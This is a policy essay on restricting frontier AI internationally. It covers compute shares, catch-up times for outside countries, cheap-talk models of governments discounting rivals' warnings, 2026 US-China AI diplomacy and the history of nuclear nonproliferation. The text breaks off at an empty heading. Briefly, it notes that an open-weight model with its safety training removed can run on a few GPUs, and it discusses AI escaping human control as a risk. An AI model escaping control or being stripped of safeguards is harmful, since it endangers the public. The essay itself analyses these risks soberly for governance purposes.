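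Other plausible inputs give very different dates. When Gan puts the scenario's own risks into the game, a race is so deadly at first that the leader would rather wait than restart after catching a cheat, so its threat to restart doesn't deter cheating. Safety research makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, and cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4. If the leader's risk is 25% instead of 75%, cooperation breaks down almost immediately at the original monitoring cost, because the governments gain less from cooperating.

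The shrinking response time is a more reliable result than any of the dates because it follows from letting compute grow during the pause. Gan assumes growth close to the recent trend. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months. An agreement could slow this growth by limiting the number of chips as well as their use. If neither country could add research capacity, the response time would stop shrinking.

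### Countries outside the United States and China

Few other countries have much compute. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That leaves about 18% for everyone else. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so the rest of the world might have about three million between them. (This combines two different data sets and is only a rough guide.)

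Most of these countries have not used their chips to train frontier models. The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used in frontier training, according to a chart by the writer Dror Poleg based on Epoch AI's database of notable models up to August 2026. Germany, Japan and France had long been important in ordinary supercomputing, but they had only marginal shares when Epoch AI looked at large clusters in May 2025.

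Still, a rich country could buy enough computing power for a large training run. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* profile describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents and an estimated cost of \$6.4 billion. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, the data centre could complete a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP in about five weeks and one of $10^{27}$ FLOP in about a year. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with about 14 times the capacity, could complete the larger run in under a month.

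If a restriction stopped the leading AI developers, a country outside it would have more time to catch up, because the frontier would no longer be moving. Leicht's \$500 billion estimate for a group of democracies, which makes frontier development seem out of reach for one middle-sized country, is the cost of pursuing a frontier that keeps advancing.

Gan's formula for a follower that gets nothing from diffusion gives some idea of how much time. Take a country with 1% of the leader's compute that is a year behind when the leader stops. If the leader is the whole United States, 1% is about 120,000 H100-equivalents, or one and a half Horingers. The country's research capacity is the square root of 1%, or a tenth of the leader's. If its compute doubles every six months, it reaches the leader's old position in

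$$\frac{12}{\ln 2}\ln\left(1 + \frac{0.5}{0.1}\right) \approx 31 \text{ months}.$$

This is close to MIRI's guess of a couple of years. But after 31 months of doubling, the country would have over four million H100-equivalents, more than all the countries outside the United States and China seem to have now. If it couldn't add any chips, the same progress would take about 87 months, or more than seven years. The calculation relies on all of Gan's assumptions about research, and copying what the leader had done would shorten both times. Still, it suggests that the danger from a small outsider depends more on the chips it can still get than on the chips it starts with.

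Some possible outsiders plan to get a lot of compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists 5 gigawatts of announced projects in each of the United Arab Emirates and India, 4 in South Korea, 3.6 in Canada, 3.5 in Saudi Arabia and 2.5 in Brazil. Companies often announce data centres that they never build, but even a tenth of the Emirati plan would be about three times the 0.17 gigawatts that Horinger's chips use. Europe 2031 forecasts that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will have around 11% of the world's compute by the end of the decade.

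A government doesn't necessarily control the chips on its territory. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the US government can regulate all five. A non-participating country could seize a foreign company's data centre in a crisis, though it would probably lose the company's engineers and access to new chips. Many of the chips in such data centres have never been used to train a frontier model (the leading developers probably don't use most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI), but the country could use them to train one.

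On current figures, China is the only country whose refusal to take part would leave a second frontier programme in place. Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, Canada, India and the Gulf states could perhaps build one within several years if they could buy the chips and hire the people. For most other countries, the more realistic worry is that they would host someone else's project.

### Using models that already exist

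A country that could never train a frontier model can download a slightly out-of-date one. OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the parameters of R1, which was about as good at mathematics and programming. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, which suggests a similar lag for open-weight models in general, since many of the best ones are Chinese. The lag varies with the task, and a model that matches a rival on published tests may be worse at practical work.

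If a restriction ended both frontier training and the publication of new models, every country would still have the last open-weight models, perhaps half a year behind the last closed ones. A non-participating country that wanted to build superintelligence would start from those models and could use them to help with its research.

Misusing an existing AI model takes much less hardware than training a new one. MIRI's draft treaty allows up to 16 H100s outside a monitored facility, which together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion parameters take up about 670 gigabytes at one byte each. A criminal gang or an intelligence service could therefore run R1, with its safety training removed, in a country that fully complied with the treaty.

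So a non-participating state adds less to this danger than to the danger of a new frontier model, because the files are already everywhere. It could still make things worse by refusing to prosecute people who use AI for fraud or hacking. Those harms mostly add up, so each country that prosecutes reduces the total. Biological weapons are an exception. If an existing model could help someone make a contagious pathogen, releasing the pathogen anywhere could harm every country, which is why Barrett treats defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good. A cap on training would not reduce this risk. Governments would have to control laboratory supplies or prevent the publication of models that could give such help.

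### What to measure

The most useful number would be how long a country with a given supply of chips and researchers would take to reach a given dangerous capability without learning anything more from the leaders. If every country likely to stay out would need twenty years, a restriction could leave them out for now and concentrate on China and the United States, but if they would need only two, a long halt would require nearly every country to take part.

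Nobody has measured this, but parts of it look measurable. Gan's formula implies that diffusion supplies 58% of the follower's progress if it lags by eight months, and 94% if it lags by four. A follower that depends mostly on diffusion should slow down soon after the leader stops. In the simple version with a six-month lag, its speed falls by more than half within six months, while the speed of a follower that relied on its own research would not change. Researchers could check whether Chinese companies slow down when their American competitors delay or withhold new models. They would have to allow for changes in the chip supply over the same months, and one short delay would prove little.

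A controlled test would be cleaner. A government could give a competent team a fixed number of chips and everything published before a certain date, deny it access to later models, and measure how long it took to match one. Comparing several teams with different amounts of compute would show whether quadrupling the chips only doubles the speed, as Gan assumes. The test would be expensive, and it would be wise to choose a target that other developers had already passed, to avoid creating anything new.

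The dangers in different countries may be independent or come from one shared problem, and even a very good estimate of the time would not settle which. The answer depends on why a powerful system might escape control, which safety researchers disagree about. If the cause is mostly careless developers, each country that joins a restriction removes some of the danger, but if nobody knows how to control such a system, one country that continues development is enough to cause a loss of control.

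## Why governments refuse, and what they have done about AI so far

A government can disregard a warning about AI for reasons that have little to do with whether the warning is true. It may fear a rival, want the money, or resent the country giving the advice. It may also disbelieve the warning, or lack staff who could act on it. Outsiders often can't tell which reason matters most, because a minister who fears an enemy and one protecting a local company will both talk about competitiveness.

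### Security, domestic politics and norms

In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), the political scientist Scott Sagan set out three models. In the security model, a state builds the bomb because an enemy has it or might get it. The Soviet Union followed the United States, China followed both, India followed China, and Pakistan followed India. In the domestic politics model, the bomb serves people inside the country, such as scientists who want budgets or politicians who want votes. In the norms model, a government acts on its idea of how a respectable modern state behaves. On this account, France built the bomb to become a great power again, and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its soil partly to be accepted as a responsible new state.

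A single decision can fit several models. India's 1974 nuclear test may have been a response to China's 1964 test, or an attempt to win support for Indira Gandhi's government, which was unpopular in 1974 and gained support from the test. The ten-year gap makes fear of China a weaker explanation. The right remedy depends on the motive. An ally's promise of protection might satisfy a frightened government but would do nothing about a lobby of ambitious scientists. Sagan also warned that remedies can conflict. American promises to defend allies with nuclear weapons reassure those allies but make nuclear weapons look useful to other countries.

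Fear of a rival is common in the AI debate. At a summit on military AI in February 2026, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves more than their adversaries, according to Asia Financial. In an October interview with Mint (2026), Sandeep Kumar Shukla, who directs an Indian technology institute and does not speak for the government, asked how Washington could make sure that China would not speed up if American companies slowed down.

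Domestic politics probably matters more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons, because AI makes money. China's State Council published an "AI Plus" plan in August 2025 that aims for AI agents and similar products to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A month earlier, the White House had titled its own plan *Winning the Race*. Companies can also have direct access to decision-makers. After Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a speed limit on AI in September 2026, President Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, while Huang was on stage. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump told the audience that nothing Amodei had said would "stop our progress" (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*).

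Members of a cabinet can also disagree. In Washington, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has favoured selling American chips to China, while the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has taken a harder line, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Domestic pressure sometimes works against AI development. KJZZ reports that voters from both parties opposed the unrestricted growth of data centres in the November midterm elections, and that a series of technology outages had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director. Trump made his most conciliatory remarks about AI safety that same month. If this pressure continues, it might change American policy more than any foreign government's advice would.

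The normative arguments in this debate are mostly about sovereignty and status. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Common Dreams, 2026). Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told Forlini that China "does not need U.S. permission" to speed up or slow down.

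Countries that are behind in AI also have reason to resent a limit set at today's frontier. Under MIRI's draft treaty, American and Chinese companies could keep using models that exceed the training limit, but nobody else could ever train one like them. India has long made a similar complaint about the NPT. A government might accept all of MIRI's claims about superintelligence and still find this arrangement insulting. Sharing the benefits of existing models or giving latecomers real votes in the body that sets the limit might make it more acceptable.

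### Disbelief and weak administration

Hiroshima showed the world that nuclear weapons worked, but governments have seen no comparable demonstration of an AI system escaping human control and causing a catastrophe, so a leader can more easily conclude that the danger is imaginary. Trump called the technology "almost completely good" in November 2026, though he said it had "some bad elements", according to VOA. In September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, described the American debate about AI risk as "fear-mongering" that would hamper sound global governance.

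Leaders may take the dangers of AI more seriously than they admit. Both governments agreed later that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, which would be pointless if they expected no serious incidents. But they could want the channel for cyberattacks or malfunctioning weapons without thinking that superintelligence might kill everyone.

Some governments have no real position. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, were party to none of the seven prominent non-UN AI initiatives it examined. Many had probably never been invited or had no officials available to send. Low-income countries also lack incident response teams, which suggests the same limited capacity.

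### Why governments discount a rival's warning

Advice is less persuasive when the adviser would gain from it. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much less in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the founding paper on "cheap talk", which means messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the listener can't check.

Suppose that the true danger of AI, $\theta$, is somewhere between 0 and 1, and that the listener at first considers every value equally likely. The adviser knows $\theta$. The listener wants to choose a level of restraint equal to $\theta$, but the adviser would profit from a slower competitor and so wants the listener to choose $\theta + b$. (In the standard version, each side's loss is the square of the distance from the level it wants.) If the listener believed every statement exactly, the adviser would exaggerate. The listener knows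 this and can't take precise statements at face value. Crawford and Sobel showed that the adviser can then credibly distinguish only $N$ grades of danger, where $N$ is the largest whole number for which

$$2bN(N-1) < 1.$$

With a small bias of $b = 0.02$, the adviser can convey five grades of danger. With $b = 0.1$, the adviser can convey only two, "low" for a danger below 0.3 and "high" for one above it. The listener responds to "high" with a restraint of 0.65, the average of the values between 0.3 and 1, so dangers of 0.35 and 0.95 get the same response. Once $b$ reaches 0.25, the listener learns nothing from the adviser and acts on what he already thought.

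American advice to China probably has a large $b$. Amodei asked both countries to agree on a speed limit, but he also repeated his view that the United States should not sell advanced chips to China. Boris Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Forlini that Amodei's letter was "self-serving editorializing", timed for when the gap between American and Chinese models was shrinking. Babic may be wrong about Amodei's motives, but an adviser's sincerity doesn't help if the listener can't tell that he is sincere. Trump was also suspicious, telling reporters in September that "they want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

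One way around the problem is to find an adviser with less to gain. The UN now has a scientific panel on AI, but the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing its 40 members in February 2026, while 117 countries in the General Assembly voted in favour. The governments behind Finland's call for control of frontier models have few frontier companies to protect. Still, they would become relatively stronger if the leaders slowed down, so their $b$ isn't zero.

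A rival that restrained itself first, at some real sacrifice, would give the listener better evidence that it believed its own warning. A rival could also supply evidence that the listener can test. If American researchers described a dangerous behaviour and how to produce it, Chinese researchers could look for the same behaviour in their own models without trusting anyone in Washington. Bessent said in a November speech that he expects the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Such an exchange, if it happens, would be more useful than another warning.

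### Three declarations

In February 2025, about 60 countries signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at a summit in Paris (the Paris Call of November 2026 is a separate text). China, India and France signed, but the United States and Britain did not. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The British government, by contrast, thought the declaration was too unclear about global governance and did not properly address the harder questions of national security.

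The declaration on military AI came a year later, at the summit in Spain where Brekelmans spoke. Only 35 of the 85 countries there endorsed it, according to Asia Financial. They included Britain, France, Germany, Canada, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China. The non-binding text sets out 20 principles. Signatories affirm that humans are responsible for AI-powered weapons, support clear chains of command, and agree to share information about their national oversight "where consistent with national security".

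At the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024, around 60 countries, including the United States but not China, had endorsed a more modest "blueprint for action". Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable with the more concrete policies in the 2026 text. Several delegates blamed tension between the United States and its European allies, which had made some countries hesitant to sign anything jointly. A binding limit would have to be far more concrete than the 2026 text, so the refusals would be worse news for it if discomfort with the policies were the only reason.

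The New Delhi summit, also in February 2026, produced a broader declaration on AI. When India released the text, press reports said that more than 80 countries had endorsed it, as India's technology minister had hoped, and that the United States and China were among them. Kratsios had made his remark about global governance the day before the expected release, and Common Dreams had concluded that the United States would apparently not endorse the declaration. The declaration was voluntary and contained few concrete commitments, so the United States could endorse it and still reject global governance. Its endorsement is therefore very little evidence of what it would do if offered a treaty.

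### The talks on autonomous weapons

Negotiations on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human choosing each one, are a better test because many of the participants want binding rules. They take place in Geneva under a 1980 convention on certain conventional weapons. More than 120 countries met there in November 2026, and nearly 100 of them pushed to adopt binding rules quickly, according to Mother Jones. The United States, Israel and Russia objected, which was enough to block quick adoption because the convention works by consensus. The countries agreed to spend two more years on proposals, which may be for optional rules.

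The International Committee of the Red Cross had wanted governments to draft binding rules within a year, ban the use of autonomous weapons against people, and restrict them to military targets. These demands are narrow compared with a halt to frontier AI, because armies could still use AI for planning, intelligence and logistics, and the rules would not affect the civilian industry. Governments that reject them would presumably find a general limit on AI much harder to accept, unless they thought superintelligence endangered them in a way that autonomous weapons do not. MIRI's argument depends on that difference, which the Geneva talks did not test.

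Votes at the UN General Assembly are less informative, because its resolutions are recommendations. In December 2023, 152 countries, including the United States, supported a resolution that asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons in a report. Four countries voted against it, including Russia and India, and eleven abstained, including China, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Many supporters wanted the resolution to lead to binding rules, but three years later, after a change of president, the United States opposed such rules. Its vote for the report evidently did not commit it to accepting the report's conclusions.

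### Washington and Beijing, May to November 2026

The United States and China have been more willing to discuss AI with each other than to accept rules from a large group of countries. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little followed until May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would start a dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*.

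Trump made clear before the next summit, in Washington in late September, that he did not want a slowdown. "Whoever wins AI, wins!" he wrote on 14 September. He later said that AI would be a big topic at the summit but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same, as Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reported. Xi was more cautious in Washington, saying that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control". That goal does not in itself rule out developing AI as fast as possible.

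In a fact sheet on the September summit, the White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents (quoted in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed both in writing. The two sides did not define an incident, and Berkowitz noted that it was also unclear what each would have to tell the other. After the summit, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", citing its lead over China, which he put at a year or more.

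Trump treats the lead as a reason to keep developing AI, as the moratorium model described earlier would predict for a leader who thinks AI is almost completely good. ChinaTalk's estimate suggests the lead may be smaller than he thinks.

The White House fact sheet claimed that the US and China had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance to" the American position and "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Since the two governments' accounts differed even on what to call AI, one side's report of a limit on it would need checking.

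Most of what has been reported about their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, comes only from the Chinese side. According to the official Chinese summary, carried in the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. China also wrote that both sides had pledged to cooperate more on AI. The United States had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared. Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration the same day, which Republic World's *Russia, China, US Adopt 'Declaration Towards Peace'* quotes at length. The declaration covers nuclear risks, energy supplies, UN reform and the International Criminal Court, and does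 not mention AI.

The most specific commitment came from a CNBC interview on 20 November, in which Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he said they had agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without a human, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first rule would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might cover only the decision to start a campaign. Drafters of a written text would have had to choose between them, but VOA reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks.

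Trump went further the same day. He said of AI that the "problem is, it may be too super", and announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", according to KJZZ. He did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them, or how they would apply. Fox News had already reported him saying that both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

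This was a change of tone for a president who had insisted two months earlier that a smart president was the only guardrail the country needed. It was also consistent with his objection to global rules. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that week, he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but a deal between two leaders involves no UN body. If he objects mainly to international institutions, he might accept a bilateral deal, and the two-member council in MIRI's draft would suit him better than a treaty run from Geneva.

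None of the statements, written or reported, limits how capable an AI system either country may build. American policy in the same weeks aimed to stay ahead of China. On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the understanding on military AI was unrelated to that competition.

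Beijing opposed the new chip rules and threatened countermeasures. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, thinks the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). That seems a fair description of Bessent's position.

China's policy is also to develop AI. Since 2023 it has required companies to register AI services they offer to the public and to assess their security, but these rules largely govern the content the services produce. Paul Triolo, a consultant on technology policy, told Forlini that Xi wanted a "serious dialogue on frontier AI model safety". He added that the two countries had not yet reached a basic agreement on which models to test, how to test them, or what role governments should play. Without such an agreement, neither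 country could check whether the other was keeping a promise to slow down.

### Russia, India, Israel, the Gulf states and North Korea

There is much less evidence about other possible holdouts, and most of it concerns weapons. Their nuclear policies are a poor guide to whether they would accept limits on AI. India, Israel and North Korea are all outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that reflects particular wars and enemies, and a limit on training runs would require something different of them.

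India seems to like being at the centre of AI diplomacy but dislike rules that might bind it. It co-chaired the 2025 Paris summit, signed the declaration and hosted the next summit. But it has refused to join the NPT for more than half a century, and it voted against the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons. Its technology ministry concluded in guidelines published in November 2025 that a separate AI law was not yet needed. India has not said publicly how it would respond to a cap on frontier training, and Shukla's prediction that some countries would keep developing AI outside an agreement is his personal view.

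Israel signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, which is binding but does not cover national defence, and then opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons. This suggests that a government can accept limits on civilian uses of AI while rejecting limits on its army, so Israel might join a treaty on frontier AI only if it excluded military projects. That exclusion would leave the same gap as the civilian scheme proposed by Trager and colleagues.

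Russia has been the most consistent opponent of rules on autonomous weapons. It voted against the 2023 resolution and a similar one in 2024, and took the same position in Geneva. Putin's remark that the leader in AI will rule the world is weak evidence of current policy, because it is nearly a decade old and comes from a talk to students. Russia signed nothing on AI in Shenzhen. It has few of the chips that a large training run needs, so its attitude to a frontier limit may matter less than its veto on the Security Council.

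The Gulf states are harder to classify. The Emirates abstained in 2023 but signed both Finland's call for control of frontier models and the San Francisco Declaration on supply chains. They also plan data centres on a scale that makes sense only with American companies and chips. On 20 November, Trump said his administration would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. He may not mean it literally, but if it became policy, the Emirates would lose much of what they had hoped to gain by staying close to Washington, and might look for another supplier. Saudi Arabia also abstained in 2023. Its announced projects suggest that it wants a large AI industry, but they don't show whether it would accept inspectors.

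North Korea abstained on the 2023 resolution and voted against the 2024 one. Its position on frontier AI is not publicly known. It would probably resist any inspections, though this is a guess based on its general conduct.

### What refusing a declaration predicts

Declining a declaration that costs nothing to sign looks like a bad sign, and it usually is one. How bad depends on how many willing governments also decline for incidental reasons. Suppose that 20% of governments would join a binding limit on frontier AI, that these governments refuse a typical declaration 20% of the time, and that the others refuse it 50% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) The chance that a government which refused would nevertheless join the binding limit is then

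$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.2}{0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5} \approx 9\%.$$

A government that signed the declaration would have a 29% chance of joining the restriction. That chance would rise to 67% if the declaration were demanding enough that 90% of the unwilling governments refused to sign it. The New Delhi text was so easy to accept that endorsing it is almost no evidence that a government would join. The military AI declaration was slightly more demanding, so endorsing it is probably slightly better evidence.

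A government's reason for refusing affects whether it would accept a stricter agreement. Britain turned down the Paris declaration partly because it was too vague, and a stricter text might have won its support. A government that fears a rival could sensibly reject a pledge the rival is free to ignore but accept a treaty with inspections, like either state in the stag hunt described earlier. But a government that doesn't believe in the danger, or rejects international oversight in principle, would object even more to a binding agreement. American officials have given both reasons, along with the fear of losing to China.

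A country's position can also change because its government reconsiders or voters elect a new one. The United States endorsed the military AI text in 2024 and refused the next one in 2026 under a different president. Trump has two years left in office, and a treaty on AI could easily take longer than that to negotiate and ratify. His successor might be more willing to join, or might refuse to ratify a treaty that Trump had signed.

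The Geneva talks are the best available evidence on binding rules, and there the United States, Israel and Russia opposed what most other countries wanted. In AI diplomacy so far, smaller countries have more often advised the great powers than the reverse, and the great powers have mostly rejected the advice. This differs from the usual picture of a holdout as a small or isolated state that ignores the great powers. A limit on frontier AI would cover almost no frontier training if the United States and China both stayed out.

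## What advice, pressure and force did to states seeking nuclear weapons

The United States has pressed many governments to give up nuclear weapons programmes. Some dismantled their programmes completely, while others went on to test a bomb. Across eight of these cases, the outcome depended heavily on what Washington could take away and how badly each government thought it needed the weapon.

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms in the fuel of a working reactor, and a reprocessing plant separates it out. An enrichment plant concentrates the rare form of uranium that sustains an explosion. Both kinds of plant also have civilian uses, so a government seeking a bomb can say it is building them for nuclear power.

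### South Korea and Taiwan

In 1970 the United States decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from South Korea. President Park Chung-hee began to doubt that the Americans would defend South Korea against the North, and he started a secret nuclear weapons project. Declassified documents collected by Burr (2017) in *The United States and South Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* show that by late 1974 American officials had heard he wanted bombs by 1977. Park was buying a small reprocessing plant from France that could have produced 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki.

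Washington asked Seoul to cancel the plant. It first warned mildly that the plant might jeopardise an American loan for a power reactor, as Lodal and Elliott told the secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott*. South Korea's acting foreign minister refused in September 1975 and again in October, saying that the plant was for research and that Japan was doing the same thing. South Korea's ambassador in Washington had argued that the plant was too small to matter, but when an American official gave him the figure of 20 kilograms, he called the point "devastating". But Park made the decision himself, and he didn't change his mind.

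On 18 November 1975, in *Korean Reprocessing*, the senior diplomats Habib and Lord (1975) told Kissinger that the South Korean government seemed to think the Americans were bluffing. They proposed threatening to withdraw \$249 million in reactor credits, but not threatening the military alliance. *Park Chung Hee, the US-ROK Strategic Relationship, and the Bomb* (Hayes, Moon and Bruce, 2011) describes later meetings at which American officials told Park's ministers that the programme threatened the alliance itself. Park ended the French negotiations in January 1976 and suspended the whole weapons project that December.

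Canada and France also cooperated, which left South Korea with few other suppliers. Canada had made membership of the NPT a condition of selling South Korea a reactor, and South Korea ratified the treaty in April 1975. France said it would accept a cancellation if its company recovered the \$4 million it had already spent, though Kissinger's staff couldn't find an acceptable way to pay.

Threats were only part of the reason Park stopped. Hayes and colleagues think he was mainly responding to new signs that the United States would defend South Korea. After North Korean soldiers killed two Americans at the border in August 1976, the United States sent warships and flew daily B-52 practice bombing runs, a bigger reaction than Park had expected. The CIA concluded in 1978 that the project's poor progress and the lack of any immediate need for a bomb had also influenced him. South Korean researchers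 still tried to keep the option open, and missile work resumed in September 1977, but the CIA found no sign that anyone was designing a nuclear weapon.

Taiwan gave in to pressure more often because it kept restarting its nuclear work. It feared China and could see that the United States was moving towards recognising Beijing. In 1973 it told American visitors that it had dropped the idea of a reprocessing plant. Diplomatic cables in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) show that Taiwan promised to stop all reprocessing work in September 1976, after the Americans found evidence of a secret effort to acquire the technology. The cables also show that within months its nuclear institute was in touch with a Dutch firm about the same technology, and that an inspector found an exit from the reactor's fuel pond that nobody was monitoring.

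In 1977 the Carter administration demanded that Taiwan suspend its research reactor, hand over its plutonium, end work on enrichment and reprocessing, and redirect its research towards producing electricity. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo accepted. The following year American inspectors suspected a secret enrichment programme elsewhere, and Chiang had to promise again that Taiwan would not develop nuclear weapons. He complained that Washington was treating his country "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". He was probably right, but Taiwan depended on the United States for its defence and its reactor fuel.

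Even these inspections missed a facility for handling highly radioactive material, which broke Taiwan's earlier promises. American officials found it only after Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear institute and a CIA informant, fled to the United States in January 1988. *The World* (Los Angeles Times, 1988), citing the *New York Times*, reported that under American pressure Taiwan stopped building a plant that could have produced plutonium and shut down its largest civilian reactor. This was sixteen years after the first American intelligence estimate.

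### Israel and Pakistan

Israel and Pakistan also received American help, but neither stopped seeking nuclear weapons. Israel built a reactor at Dimona with French assistance in the late 1950s and early 1960s. President Kennedy demanded regular visits by American scientists, and in 1963 he warned Israel's prime minister that American support could be seriously jeopardized if the United States could not get reliable information about the project. Israel allowed visits about once a year until 1969. Israel controlled what the visitors saw, and they never found the underground plant where it separated plutonium.

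Israel had less to lose from defying Washington than South Korea did. France, its main arms supplier until 1967, had provided the reactor, and no American troops defended Israel's borders. American leaders were also reluctant to carry out their threats. In 1968 officials wanted to sell Israel Phantom fighter jets only if it signed the NPT, but President Johnson sold the jets without that condition. In 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir apparently reached a private understanding that Israel would not test or announce a weapon and that Washington would stop pressing it to join the treaty. According to Hayes and colleagues, Park's staff compared South Korea with Israel and concluded that Washington would eventually tolerate a Korean bomb too.

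Pakistan began its programme in 1972, soon after losing what is now Bangladesh in a war with an Indian-backed independence movement. India's nuclear test in 1974 made it more determined. In 1976 Kissinger offered American attack aircraft if Pakistan cancelled a French reprocessing plant, and threatened to cut off aid if it did not. Pakistan refused. France later withdrew from the deal under American pressure, but Pakistan was already pursuing enrichment with equipment that Abdul Qadeer Khan's network bought abroad.

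The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979, when it had evidence of the country's enrichment plant. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan as a route for arms to the Afghan resistance, so in 1981 the Reagan administration set the sanctions aside and arranged \$3.2 billion in economic and military aid. By the time the United States cut off aid again in 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, Pakistan could probably assemble a bomb. Pakistan turned down an American offer of aid and weapons in exchange for not testing, and tested several bombs in May 1998, about two weeks after India did.

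A threat is weak if the government making it needs the target's help with something more urgent. During the 1980s Pakistan's leaders could see that the United States wanted their cooperation against the Soviet Union more than it wanted to stop them from building a bomb. They also feared India far more than they feared losing American aid, and the United States had not promised to fight India on their behalf.

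### Libya and South Africa

Libya had been under UN sanctions since 1992 over the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie, and under American sanctions for longer. It wanted to sell oil normally and end its isolation. In March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, it approached Britain about a deal that would cover its weapons programmes. In October, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which made its nuclear programme harder to deny. In December, Colonel Gaddafi publicly gave up the programme, and American aircraft flew much of its equipment to Tennessee. The United States lifted most of its sanctions the next year.

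People still argue about whether fear of invasion or the promise of trade did more to persuade Libya to abandon its nuclear weapons programme. Libya had been exploring better relations since the 1990s, so the Iraq war can't be the whole explanation. Libya also had relatively little to give up, because it had bought a great deal of equipment but was still far from being able to use it to make a bomb.

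South Africa had already built six bombs. The United States had stopped supplying it with reactor fuel and had urged it to join the NPT, and in 1977 Soviet and American pressure led it to abandon a test site in the Kalahari desert, but the programme continued. Its military situation improved in the late 1980s, as Cuba agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola, Namibia approached independence and the Soviet threat faded. President F. W. de Klerk, who wanted to end his country's isolation, ordered the bombs' destruction soon after taking office in 1989. Some historians think he also didn't want the next government, which the black majority would elect, to inherit them. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, and de Klerk revealed in 1993 that the bombs had existed.

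In terms of the earlier inequality, Libya responded mostly to a larger reward for restraint, $R$, and relief from the penalty, $P$. For South Africa, the gain from having the weapon, $G$, had collapsed. Outsiders had helped to negotiate peace in the region, but no one paid de Klerk to give up the bombs. Libya's bargain looked worse after 2011, when NATO aircraft supported a rebellion that overthrew Gaddafi and ended in his death. North Korea has cited his fate as a reason to keep its own weapons.

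### India and North Korea

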